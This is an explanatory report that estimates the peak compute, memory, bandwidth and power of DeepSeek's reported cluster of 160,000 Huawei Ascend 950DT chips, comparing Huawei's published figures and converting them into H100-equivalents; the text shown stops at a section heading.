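# The compute and power of DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips

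## The reported plan and the units for measuring it

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models and sells access to them. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group, designs the Ascend line of AI accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic such models need. On 4 September 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, among the newest chips in that line, at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The chip count is the only precise quantity in the story, but it can be combined with Huawei's published specifications to estimate how much computing the chips would supply and how much electricity they would draw.

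The 160,000 chips would fill only part of the data center. From here on, "cluster" means those chips alone and "site" means the whole development.

### What Bloomberg reported

According to TechNode, a news outlet that covers Chinese technology, DeepSeek wants the chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. It has no current plans to use them for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers (its weights) using large amounts of data. DeepSeek chose this limit. Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, notes in its account of the same report that Huawei also designed the 950DT for more demanding work.

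The plan is reported as "at least" 160,000 chips, so the cluster could be larger. Peak computing and power both scale in proportion to the number of chips, so every further 10,000 would add 6.25% of the totals for 160,000. The site might also grow beyond its present design, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), a Chinese account of the plan. Huawei's limited output could stretch delivery past a year.

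Most of the September accounts give the location only as "Inner Mongolia". The city and the opening date come from an earlier Bloomberg report, which 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026) relayed in Chinese on 31 July. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to add one gigawatt in Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing, by building its own facility and leasing further capacity from other companies. Two of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek was pushing to have at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Nobody then knew which chips it would use. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* treats the July site and the Huawei order as one project. This is very probably right, because the owner, region and size all match.

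### How firm the plan is

Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) notes that neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed the plan. The Next Web adds that nobody has disclosed whether DeepSeek has signed a contract. It also describes the size of the order and the chip model as undisclosed, which seems to conflict with the other accounts, since they all give both. It may mean that the companies have published neither. The figure of 160,000 comes only from one news organization's unnamed sources.

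The evidence for the site is stronger than the evidence for the order. In April 2026 DeepSeek advertised jobs in Ulanqab for a data center delivery manager and an operations engineer, according to 虎嗅网's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), and the city's data bureau lists the company among those with model-training projects there. The article infers that DeepSeek was probably already renting space in other firms' buildings. 凤凰网科技 cites a separate job advertisement that mentions building a gigawatt-scale data center campus. These sources show that DeepSeek is setting up in the city and considering a project of roughly the reported scale, but none of them mentions 160,000 Huawei chips.

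Coverage since September has added little about the order. In mid-September, 虎嗅网's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026) estimated that the chips alone would cost more than 40 billion yuan, based on 160,000 chips at a reported quote of at least 250,000 yuan each. It noted that the final price and delivery schedule were not public. In October, 旧叔's commentary *DeepSeek 站在了 IPO 门前* (2026) linked the battery maker CATL's investment in DeepSeek to cheap power for the gigawatt-class site, but gave no new detail on the hardware.

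The most useful later evidence is DeepSeek's own release, on 1 December 2026, of the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the company says Ascend 950 hardware already handles substantial customer traffic. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) identifies the machine as "950DT-PC16 UBL128". So the 950DT has moved from Huawei's roadmap to working hardware, and DeepSeek can run a commercial model on it. Neither article gives a chip count or a location, and the announcement does not confirm the Ulanqab order.

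### What the reports leave open

Nobody has reported which server would hold the chips, and the choice affects the power per chip and the cooling. Huawei's product pages describe a 64-chip, mainly liquid-cooled cabinet and a separate 8-chip, air-cooled server. According to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), DeepSeek expects to cut the price of its Pro model once Ascend 950 "supernodes" arrive in volume. A supernode is a large group of chips with links fast enough for them to work as one machine. Huawei's is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which is built from the 64-chip cabinets and joins up to 8,192 chips. This suggests that DeepSeek would use the cabinets, but the evidence is weak because the remark is about prices and doesn't specify what DeepSeek would order.

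The chips' memory is also uncertain. The same article gives 144 gigabytes per chip, the figure on Huawei's roadmap, but no account of the order specifies a memory version. This uncertainty matters more for serving users than for most other uses, as explained below.

Channel Insider asks what hardware would fill the rest of the site, and no one has answered. It could be more Ascend chips, Nvidia chips or something else, so nobody can work out the site's total compute from the cluster's. It is also unclear whether the "one gigawatt" covers only DeepSeek's own building or the leased capacity as well, and whether it includes cooling or only the computers.

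### Operations per second and number formats

Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. This takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes. Convenient units are the petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second) for AI chips and the exaFLOP/s (10^18) for whole clusters.

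A figure in FLOP/s means little without its number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. Four bits allow only 16 different patterns, compared with 256 for eight bits and 65,536 for sixteen, so the shorter formats are much coarser, but they need smaller circuits and less memory traffic. On many AI chips, each halving of the bits doubles the speed, so a chip that reaches 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8 might reach 0.5 in BF16 and 2 in FP4. The announced figure for the same cluster can therefore be four times as high in FP4 as in BF16.

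Chipmakers quote a chip's peak speed, the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit did useful work in every clock cycle. Real programs fall short of the peak because data arrives late or chips wait for one another. A program's utilization is the share of the peak it achieves.

Sparsity can also distort comparisons between chips. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, typically two in every group of four weights, and their makers then advertise double the ordinary rate. Most models do not have weights in that pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, warns that Nvidia normally reports the doubled rate, so Epoch halves Nvidia's figure before making comparisons. Comparing Nvidia's figure with sparsity to another maker's figure without it understates the second chip's relative performance by a factor of two.

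### Memory bandwidth, prefill and decode

A chip has to fetch a weight from memory before it can multiply by it. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can fetch data, in terabytes (10^12 bytes) per second. The memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which chipmakers stack and package beside the processor.

Bandwidth matters more when the model is generating an answer than when it is processing the user's prompt. In the first stage, prefill, all the tokens of the prompt are available at once, so the chip can fetch a weight and apply it to thousands of them, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second stage, decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again at every step.

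For example, suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and stores them in FP8, which takes 100 gigabytes, and suppose a chip offers 1 petaFLOP/s and 4 terabytes per second. At two operations per weight, each token takes 200 billion operations, so the arithmetic units could manage 5,000 tokens per second. But fetching the weights takes a fortieth of a second, so a single answer can advance by at most 40 tokens per second, which leaves more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle. Operators therefore decode many users' answers together, so that one fetch serves all of them. Keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 125 simultaneous answers. Each answer also needs memory for its own stored context, so the capacity of the HBM limits how many can run at once.

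DeepSeek's December figures give separate speeds for the two stages. At full load, each 950DT card prefilled about 26,000 tokens per second, excluding tokens whose intermediate results were already cached, while a single answer came out at about 138 tokens per second. The second number is the speed of one user's stream, not a card's total output, though 凤凰网科技's headline presents it as a per-card speed.

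### IT power, facility power and PUE

IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing equipment needs: the AI chips, the rest of each server, and the networking and storage around them. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates the two in sequence when it knows the number of chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

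"Server power per chip" is a server's power divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes ordinary processors, memory and fans. The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI bases it on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design. A thousand chips at 1 kilowatt of server power each would need 1.14 megawatts of IT power.

PUE, power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a facility's electricity use to that of its IT equipment, usually measured over a period such as a year. Peak PUE compares their power capacities instead, and it tends to be somewhat higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, which would put the thousand-chip example at 1.37 or 1.60 megawatts of facility power. Ulanqab's cool climate suggests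 the lower end. The city averages about 4.3 degrees Celsius over the year, and China's central planning agency has called for a PUE below 1.2 in Inner Mongolia, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. However, that figure is only a target, and it does not establish how much capacity a new building needs on its hottest day.

The reported "one gigawatt" could mean facility power or IT power. If it is facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 leaves 714 to 833 megawatts for computing equipment. If it is IT power, the equipment gets the full 1,000 megawatts and the whole site needs 1,200 to 1,400. TechNode writes of "power consumption", which suggests facility power, while 凤凰网科技 writes of a gigawatt of computing capacity, which suggests IT power.

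### The H100-equivalent

To compare clusters of different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit. The usual choice is the H100, an Nvidia chip that became the standard hardware for AI work after its release in 2022. Epoch AI's definition uses peak 8-bit performance:

H100-equivalents (H100e) = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

A chip's rating in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its FP8 rate divided by the H100's, both without sparsity. Nvidia's data sheet gives the H100's rate as 3.958 petaFLOP/s with sparsity, and the rate without it is half that, 1.979. A chip rated at 1 petaFLOP/s is therefore 1 ÷ 1.979 = 0.505 H100e, so two such chips slightly exceed one H100. Dividing by 3.958 instead would give 0.253, so a result half the expected size probably reflects this mistake.

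H100e is a fair measure of the cluster's size but a poor predictor of how many users it could serve, because it counts only peak arithmetic. It leaves out memory bandwidth, so two chips with the same H100e rating can differ widely in decode speed. It also leaves out FP4 speed, since the H100 has no FP4 mode. Epoch AI chose 8-bit performance with training in mind and says that a 4-bit integer format is more likely for inference, which is reportedly all DeepSeek plans to use these chips for.

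### The order of the calculation

This report starts with the figures for one 950DT, because Huawei has published more than one set and any error in them carries through to every total. Multiplying them by 160,000 gives the cluster's peak computing, memory and bandwidth. The report then estimates the power draw from the server type and the PUE, followed by the useful work the cluster could do, which depends more on bandwidth and utilization than on peak FLOP/s. Finally, it uses Huawei's production to estimate when a cluster of this size could exist, and chooses American and Chinese sites to compare it with based on that date.

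## Choosing performance figures for one Ascend 950DT

Huawei has published three sets of performance figures for the 950DT. The highest FP8 figure is 24% above the lowest, so the cluster's total FP8 compute varies by the same percentage depending on which set is used.

### The three sets of figures

The oldest figures are the roadmap targets that Eric Xu, a deputy chairman of Huawei, announced on 18 September 2025, about a year before the chip's planned release. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) promised 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 2 in FP4, with 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

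The other two sets come from Huawei's product pages, which give totals for the 64 chips in an Atlas 950 SuperPoD cabinet and the eight in an Atlas 650E server. The Atlas 650E page still listed its totals on 29 October 2026. Dividing each total by the number of chips gives per-chip figures comparable with the roadmap's.

| | Roadmap | Cabinet | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the published total | 1 | 64 | 8 |
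| Published FP8 total, petaFLOP/s | 1 | 58.8 | 6.43 |
| Published FP4 total, petaFLOP/s | 2 | 114.1 | 12.48 |
| Published BF16 total, petaFLOP/s | not given | 31.1 | 3.40 |
| FP8 per chip, petaFLOP/s | 1 | 0.919 | 0.804 |
| FP4 per chip, petaFLOP/s | 2 | 1.783 | 1.56 |
| BF16 per chip, petaFLOP/s | not given | 0.486 | 0.425 |
| H100e per chip | 0.505 | 0.464 | 0.406 |
| Memory per chip, gigabytes | 144 | 96 | 96 |
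| Memory bandwidth per chip, terabytes per second | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bandwidth of links to other chips, terabytes per second, both directions | 2 | 1.68 | 0.784, or 1.68 for two linked servers |

The FP8 rows also apply to MXFP8, in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor, and to HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format. The chip runs all three at the same speed. The FP4 rows refer to MXFP4, the 4-bit format with shared scaling factors.

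Huawei's page for the cabinet lists SuperPoDs of 64 or 1,024 chips, whereas Xu described one of up to 8,192. The page advertises "up to 1 EFLOPS" in 8-bit formats, which is probably rounded up from 0.941 exaFLOP/s, the total for 16 cabinets at 58.8 petaFLOP/s each. If the advertised number were exact, it would give a fourth figure of 0.977 petaFLOP/s for each of 1,024 chips.

### How the chip is built

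The 950DT is a package containing several pieces of silicon, or dies. Lockwood, who keeps public reference notes on AI hardware, cites a Huawei white paper for the design, in which two dies do the computing and two handle communication with other chips. Epoch AI estimates that each compute die is about 400 square millimeters, down from about 665 in the earlier Ascend 910C. It thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall roughly at random across a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one.

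The two compute dies together hold 36 processing units. In each unit, one "Cube" core multiplies matrices, which is most of a language model's computation, and two "Vector" cores handle other operations on rows of numbers. Lockwood notes that Huawei's peak figures for the 950PR, a sister chip, combine the throughput of both kinds of core.

The 950DT's figures appear to do the same, which would explain why its speed does not quite double when the bits halve. Cube cores run FP8 at twice their BF16 rate and FP4 at four times that rate. Suppose that the Cube cores in one of the cabinet's chips supply 0.433 petaFLOP/s in BF16, and that the Vector cores add a constant 0.053:

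BF16: 0.433 + 0.053 = 0.486

FP8: 2 × 0.433 + 0.053 = 0.919

FP4: 4 × 0.433 + 0.053 = 1.785

Huawei's own figures are 0.486, 0.919 and 1.783 petaFLOP/s, so about 6% of the "FP8" peak is probably Vector arithmetic in a longer format. Nvidia's figure for the H100 counts only its matrix units, so a strict comparison would use about 0.866 petaFLOP/s for the 950DT. Similarly, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributes a quarter of the official speed gain between Huawei's earlier Ascend 910 and 910B to an apparent change in how Huawei calculates peak performance. The published totals are still the better starting point, because anyone can check them and 6% is small beside the gap between the three sets of figures.

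### How the 950DT differs from the 950PR

The 950PR uses the same compute dies as the 950DT but different memory. The full 950DT has 144 gigabytes of Huawei's HiZQ 2.0 memory, with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. The 950PR has up to 128 gigabytes of a cheaper type, HiBL 1.0, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei describes both types as HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies. It thinks the memory may be closer to LPDDR, the low-power type common in phones and laptops.

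Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT as one for decode and training. They suit different work because they have different ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth. Suppose each chip holds 80 gigabytes of weights in FP8 and has to read all of them for each new token. At the 950DT's 4 terabytes per second, this takes 20 milliseconds, which limits a single answer to 50 tokens per second. At the 950PR's 1.6 terabytes per second, it takes 50 milliseconds, and the limit is 20 tokens per second. If both chips can do 0.919 petaFLOP/s, the 950DT needs about 115 simultaneous answers to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 950PR needs about 287.

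The extra bandwidth helps much less in prefill, so an operator with both chips could use the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. Reports of DeepSeek's order mention only the 950DT, and DeepSeek used that chip for both stages in its December tests.

### Why the products are slower than the roadmap

The most likely explanation is that Huawei has switched off some of the cores. According to Lockwood, the white paper lists 950DTs with 36, 32 or 28 Cube cores. The 36-core version reaches 1.034 petaFLOP/s in FP8, 2.007 in FP4 and 0.547 in BF16, so Xu's round numbers are evidently for a chip with every core working.

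Lockwood does not give speeds for the two smaller 950DTs, but does give them for 950PRs with the same core counts:

| Cube cores | FP8, petaFLOP/s | FP4, petaFLOP/s | BF16, petaFLOP/s | Matching product figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.919 | 1.784 | 0.486 | Cabinet: 0.919, 1.783, 0.486 |
| 28 | 0.804 | 1.561 | 0.425 | Server: 0.804, 1.56, 0.425 |

Huawei's product pages do not list core counts, so this is an inference. But six numbers agree to within about 0.001 petaFLOP/s, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

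Power and cooling limits explain the figures less well. A chipmaker can save power by lowering the clock speed, which slows every core, but all three versions seem to run at the same clock speed, since dividing their FP8 figures by 36, 32 and 28 gives 28.7 teraFLOP/s (10^12 operations per second) per Cube core each time. Cooling may still have influenced which version went into which machine, since the chip in the air-cooled server has the fewest active cores.

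Chipmakers often switch off cores so that they can use dies with a defect in one or two of them, and to sell weaker and stronger versions of one design. Yield is a plausible motive for Huawei because it depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer whose most advanced process is less mature than those of its foreign rivals. CSET similarly concluded that the 910B has fewer cores than the original 910 probably because of limits on yield or manufacturing capacity. No source gives Huawei's reason for switching off cores in the 950DT.

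Neither a shortage of HBM nor measurement error explains why the server's FP8 figure is 20% below the roadmap's. A shortage might lead Huawei to fit less memory, but it would not slow the arithmetic. Measurement error is too small, since Huawei says on the server page that theoretical figures may deviate by less than 1% in tests.

### The 96 GB and 144 GB versions

Lockwood lists both the 144-gigabyte and 96-gigabyte versions at 4 terabytes per second. Bandwidth depends mainly on the number of memory stacks and the speed of their connections, while capacity also depends on the number of layers in each stack. Huawei could therefore have kept the same number of stacks and used eight layers in each instead of twelve, though this is a guess. By contrast, the smaller version of the 950PR has 112 gigabytes at 1.4 terabytes per second. Both figures are an eighth lower than the larger version's,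 as they would be if Huawei had left out part of the memory altogether.

For serving users, the missing 48 gigabytes could matter more than the missing cores. In the earlier example, 80 gigabytes of weights would leave 16 gigabytes for stored context on the smaller version and 64 on the larger, so the larger could handle about four times as many answers of the same length at once. Operators usually spread a big model over many chips, which leaves more room on each chip and reduces this advantage.

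The 96-gigabyte version is the better assumption for DeepSeek's order. Both of Huawei's product pages list it, and Epoch AI assumes it for all the 950DTs that ship in 2026. The 144-gigabyte figure comes from the roadmap and a news account that repeats it. Huawei could still supply the larger version later, when it has more HBM.

### Which figures to use

The cabinet figures make the best central case. They describe a product that Huawei sells, and DeepSeek's reported remark about waiting for "supernodes" is weak evidence that it means the cabinet rather than the server. The first cluster built on 950DTs started work in mid-November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *South China Morning Post*. Now that the hardware exists, its specifications are better evidence than targets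 from the year before.

The server figures give the lower bound, which in FP8 is 12.5% below the central case. DeepSeek might prefer air-cooled servers because they fit into ordinary data centers, including space it may lease from other companies. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page, which describes the Atlas 650E despite its title, gives the same performance figures, with a warning that the actual configuration may differ.

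The upper bound uses the roadmap figures, which are 8.8% above the central case in FP8. They would apply if Huawei supplied chips with all 36 cores working. This is possible for a large order delivered over a year or more, because yields often improve with experience. The strict maximum is the white paper's 1.034 petaFLOP/s, another 3.4% higher. Epoch AI uses 1 petaFLOP/s for the 950DT in its estimates, so its totals for a given number of these chips will be about 9% above the central case here.

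The table's FP8 row suits H100-equivalents and most comparisons between clusters. The FP4 row gives the peak for a model that DeepSeek runs in 4-bit arithmetic, and the BF16 row gives the peak for work that needs 16 bits. For decode, the most useful figure is the memory bandwidth, which is 4 terabytes per second for all three formats.

### Common mistakes and how to spot them

A memory size of 112 or 128 gigabytes means that someone has used the 950PR's figures. The mistake is easy to make because Huawei began selling a 950PR card, the Atlas 350, in March 2026, months before the 950DT was due. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) lists the card at 1.56 petaFLOP/s in FP4, the same as the per-chip figure for the 950DT in the server, so the arithmetic speed won't reveal the error. Using the 950PR's 1.4 or 1.6 terabytes per second would understate the cluster's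 memory bandwidth by 60 to 65%.

A figure of about 0.9 H100e for a single 950DT probably comes from dividing the chip's FP4 speed by the H100's FP8 speed (1.783 ÷ 1.979 = 0.90). The correct result for the cabinet's chips is 0.464, and the sparsity mistake would give about 0.23. Huawei's pages do not mention sparsity, and Epoch AI compares the 950DT's 1 petaFLOP/s with the H100's rate without sparsity. AMD's listed speeds also double with sparsity. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering AI computing capacity, notes that AMD lists its MI300X chip at 1,307 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit formats without sparsity and 2,615 with it.

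Comparisons of whole systems can go wrong in the same way. Notebookcheck, a hardware news site, wrote that Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster, with 524,288 chips, surpasses an Oracle system that reaches 2.4 zettaFLOP/s (10^21 operations per second) in FP4. By Xu's figures, the SuperCluster's 64 SuperPoDs would each reach 16 exaFLOP/s in FP4, or about 1 zettaFLOP/s together. Oracle's total is equivalent to 18.3 petaFLOP/s for each of its 131,072 Nvidia B200 chips, roughly the B200's rate with sparsity. Without sparsity, the total would be half that, about 1.2 zettaFLOP/s, so Oracle's system is still faster on paper, with a quarter as many chips.

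Lockwood's notes and Xu's speech both give 4 terabytes per second as the memory bandwidth of one chip. Huawei's cabinet page lists "64 × 96 GB total, 4.0 TB/s peak memory bandwidth" on a single line, so a reader could mistake the bandwidth figure for the cabinet's total. Each chip would then have only 0.06 terabytes per second, far too little for a chip meant for decode.

Wrong figures are more dangerous when their size is believable, as in EvoKernel's *昇腾 950*, an entry on a chip specification site. It lists 2.25 petaFLOP/s in FP8, 4.5 petaFLOP/s in FP4, 256 gigabytes of memory and 6.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. It labels these as the manufacturer's claims, but they match none of Huawei's three sets of figures. The FP8 figure is about 2.4 times the cabinet's per-chip figure and would make one 950DT faster than an H100. The entry also lists 96 AI cores, while Huawei's white paper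 lists 36 Cube cores and 72 Vector cores. Misprinted units are usually harmless because the error is so large. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, for example, gives the 950DT "144 TB" of memory, a thousand times too much.

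## Calculating the cluster's total compute and memory

The cluster's peak FP8 compute comes to between 129 and 160 exaFLOP/s, with a central figure of 147. Each total is just a quantity of hardware multiplied by its peak speed. The roadmap figures need only the chip count, but Huawei's product figures are totals for a cabinet or a server, so the first step is to count those:

160,000 ÷ 64 = 2,500 cabinets

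160,000 ÷ 8 = 20,000 servers

| Peak, petaFLOP/s | Roadmap | Cabinets | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 160,000 × 1 = 160,000 | 2,500 × 58.8 = 147,000 | 20,000 × 6.43 = 128,600 |
| FP4 | 160,000 × 2 = 320,000 | 2,500 × 114.1 = 285,250 | 20,000 × 12.48 = 249,600 |
| BF16 | not given | 2,500 × 31.1 = 77,750 | 20,000 × 3.40 = 68,000 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives totals of 160, 147 and 129 exaFLOP/s in FP8; 320, 285 and 250 in FP4; and about 78 and 68 in BF16. If all 36 cores worked on every chip, each chip would reach the white paper's 1.034 petaFLOP/s in FP8, and the FP8 total would rise to 165 exaFLOP/s.

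The 2,500 cabinets hold only the computing equipment. The 8,192-chip SuperPoD that Xu described had 128 compute cabinets and 32 communications cabinets. The same ratio would add 625 communications cabinets here, so multiplying a total cabinet count by 58.8 would give too high a result unless these were subtracted first.

A total of 156 exaFLOP/s probably comes from a rounded SuperPoD figure. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) gives 1 exaFLOP/s for a SuperPoD of 1,024 chips, and 160,000 chips would fill 156.25 such SuperPoDs. Xu's figure of 8 exaFLOP/s for 8,192 chips is also rounded, so it gives the same total.

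### Memory and bandwidth

With 96 gigabytes per chip, the likelier version, the cluster would have 15.4 petabytes of HBM. With the roadmap's 144 gigabytes it would have 23.0. The bandwidth is the same in either case:

160,000 × 96 gigabytes = 15,360,000 gigabytes = 15.4 petabytes

160,000 × 144 gigabytes = 23,040,000 gigabytes = 23.0 petabytes

160,000 × 4 terabytes per second = 640,000 terabytes per second = 640 petabytes per second

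A cabinet of 96-gigabyte chips has 6.1 terabytes of HBM. A model with a trillion weights in FP8 takes up 1 terabyte, which leaves 5.1 terabytes for the stored context of users' answers. A cabinet of the larger 144-gigabyte chips has 9.2 terabytes, which leaves 8.2, so it could hold about 60% more context.

Totals of 14.6 or 22.0 petabytes are also correct, but they count 1,024 gigabytes to the terabyte and 1,024 terabytes to the petabyte, which makes them about 5% lower than the decimal totals. Xu evidently also counted 1,024 gigabytes to the terabyte when he gave the memory of an 8,192-chip SuperPoD as 1,152 terabytes. At 144 gigabytes per chip, the SuperPoD has 1,179,648 gigabytes, or 1,180 terabytes in decimal units.

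The 1,024 chips in a SuperPoD contain 98 terabytes of HBM. Huawei advertises "256 TB unified global memory addressing" for the SuperPoD, but this is the range of addresses its processors can share. Multiplying it by 156.25 SuperPoDs gives 40 petabytes, which is the wrong figure for the cluster's memory. Each cabinet also has slots for up to 12.3 terabytes of ordinary server memory, or up to 30.7 petabytes across the cluster. The HBM totals exclude this memory, which is much slower.

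### The cluster in H100s

Dividing the FP8 totals by the H100's 1.979 petaFLOP/s gives the cluster's size in H100-equivalents:

Roadmap: 160,000 ÷ 1.979 = about 81,000 H100e

Cabinets: 147,000 ÷ 1.979 = about 74,000 H100e

Servers: 128,600 ÷ 1.979 = about 65,000 H100e

The cluster is equivalent to more than twice as many H100s in memory as in compute. Nvidia lists 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the SXM version of the H100, the version rated at 1.979 petaFLOP/s.

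| Measure | One 950DT | One H100 | Cluster in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (cabinet figures), petaFLOP/s | 0.919 | 1.979 | 74,000 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (cabinet figures), petaFLOP/s | 0.486 | 0.990 | 79,000 |
| Memory capacity, gigabytes | 96 | 80 | 192,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 3.35 | 191,000 |

Only the first row uses the earlier definition of H100e. The 16-bit result is slightly higher because the Vector cores make up a larger share of the 950DT's BF16 peak. With 144-gigabyte chips, the cluster would have as much memory as 288,000 H100s.

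The arithmetic figure fits prefill and training, and the bandwidth figure fits decode when few answers share each fetch of the weights. In between, the answer depends on how many do. Suppose that a model's weights are in FP8 and that reading the stored context takes negligible time. Bandwidth is then the limit on a 950DT up to about 115 simultaneous answers, as calculated earlier, and on an H100 up to about 295:

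(1.979 × 10^15) ÷ (2 × 3.35 × 10^12) = 295

When each chip generates up to 115 answers at once, the cluster therefore matches 191,000 H100s. At 200 answers, arithmetic speed limits the 950DT while memory bandwidth still limits the H100, so the cluster matches about 110,000 H100s. At 295 or more, it matches 74,000. Long contexts usually push decode back toward the bandwidth limit, because a chip has to read each answer's context separately.

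Inference includes both stages, so neither extreme describes the whole job. If H100s would spend half their time on prefill and half on bandwidth-limited decode, the cluster would do the work of about 107,000 of them. The calculation adds the time that one 950DT would need for each half, relative to an H100, and inverts the sum:

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.464 + 0.5 ÷ 1.194) × 160,000 = about 107,000

This assumes that both chips achieve the same share of their peak performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question.

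The same article uses the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export controls, to show the weakness of H100e. The article's purchase totals work out to only 0.15 H100e per H20, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference because of its memory bandwidth.

H100e can also mislead in comparisons between Huawei's own chips, because their ratings can use different kinds of arithmetic. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of the older Ascend 910C as 498,971 H100e, or 0.77 each, compared with 0.46 for the 950DT. At that rate, 160,000 of the older chips would be worth 123,000 H100e. But Huawei added FP8 with the 950 generation, so the 910C's rating must come from 8-bit integers, which ChinaTalk's definition also allows. A model in FP8 could not use the 910C's integer speed directly.

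### Why 160,000 chips are not one machine

Adding up the chips' peak speeds doesn't show how well they can work together. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists 1,024 chips as the maximum size of a SuperPoD in the 950 generation. At that size, the cluster's 2,500 cabinets make 156 SuperPoDs, with four cabinets left over. With the 8,192-chip version from the roadmap, the cluster would have had about 20 SuperPoDs.

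Chips communicate much more slowly across the data center than within a pair of linked servers. For the Atlas 650E, Huawei lists up to 1.68 terabytes per second between the chips in a pair, or 0.84 in each direction. Each chip's network connection to the rest of the data center carries 400 gigabits per second, or 0.05 terabytes per second, in each direction. That is about a seventeenth of the speed within the pair and an eightieth of the speed at which a chip reads its own memory.

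Training suffers most from this because all the chips working on one model have to exchange results at every step. *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (财经网, 2026), an account of Huawei's September conference, reports that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in large clusters of conventional servers. Wang Tao, Huawei's rotating chairman, told the conference that a large cluster's effective compute falls far below the combined compute of its chips (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). Huawei has a commercial reason to stress the problem, since it sells SuperPoDs as the remedy, but the slow links in its own specifications also suggest that communication limits large clusters.

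The sum is more meaningful for inference than for training. An operator can run many copies of a model at once, and copies serving different users don't need to exchange results. If each copy filled one cabinet, the cluster could run 2,500 of them, and none would need the slow network between cabinets for its arithmetic. The cluster's total would then be close to 2,500 times what one cabinet can do. Training a single model on all 160,000 chips would fall much further short of the sum.

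### How far the totals could move

The largest known uncertainty in the FP8 total is the choice of chip figures, which could put it 12.5% below or 8.8% above the central case. Counting only the Cube cores would lower the central total to 139 exaFLOP/s, or 70,000 H100 equivalents.

The reported plan is for at least 160,000 chips, so each total is a minimum for that plan. Every further 10,000 chips in cabinets would add about 9.2 exaFLOP/s, 4,600 H100e and 40 petabytes per second of bandwidth. About 14,000 extra chips would have the same effect as switching from the cabinet figures to the roadmap's. With 200,000 chips, the central estimate would be 184 exaFLOP/s, or 93,000 H100e, which is well above the range of 65,000 to 81,000. That range covers only the uncertainty about the chip, and doesn't allow for a larger order or for DeepSeek receiving fewer chips than it reportedly plans to install.

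Total HBM capacity depends mostly on the memory version, since the larger one has 50% more capacity. For a given chip count, the total bandwidth of 640 petabytes per second is the most certain of the totals, because bandwidth per chip is the same in all three sets of figures.

The choice of measure affects the result more than any of these uncertainties. The cluster's peak FP4 throughput is 3.7 times its peak BF16 throughput, and the cluster is equivalent to 2.6 times as many H100s by bandwidth as by 8-bit arithmetic.

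### Testing the method on Huawei's SuperCluster

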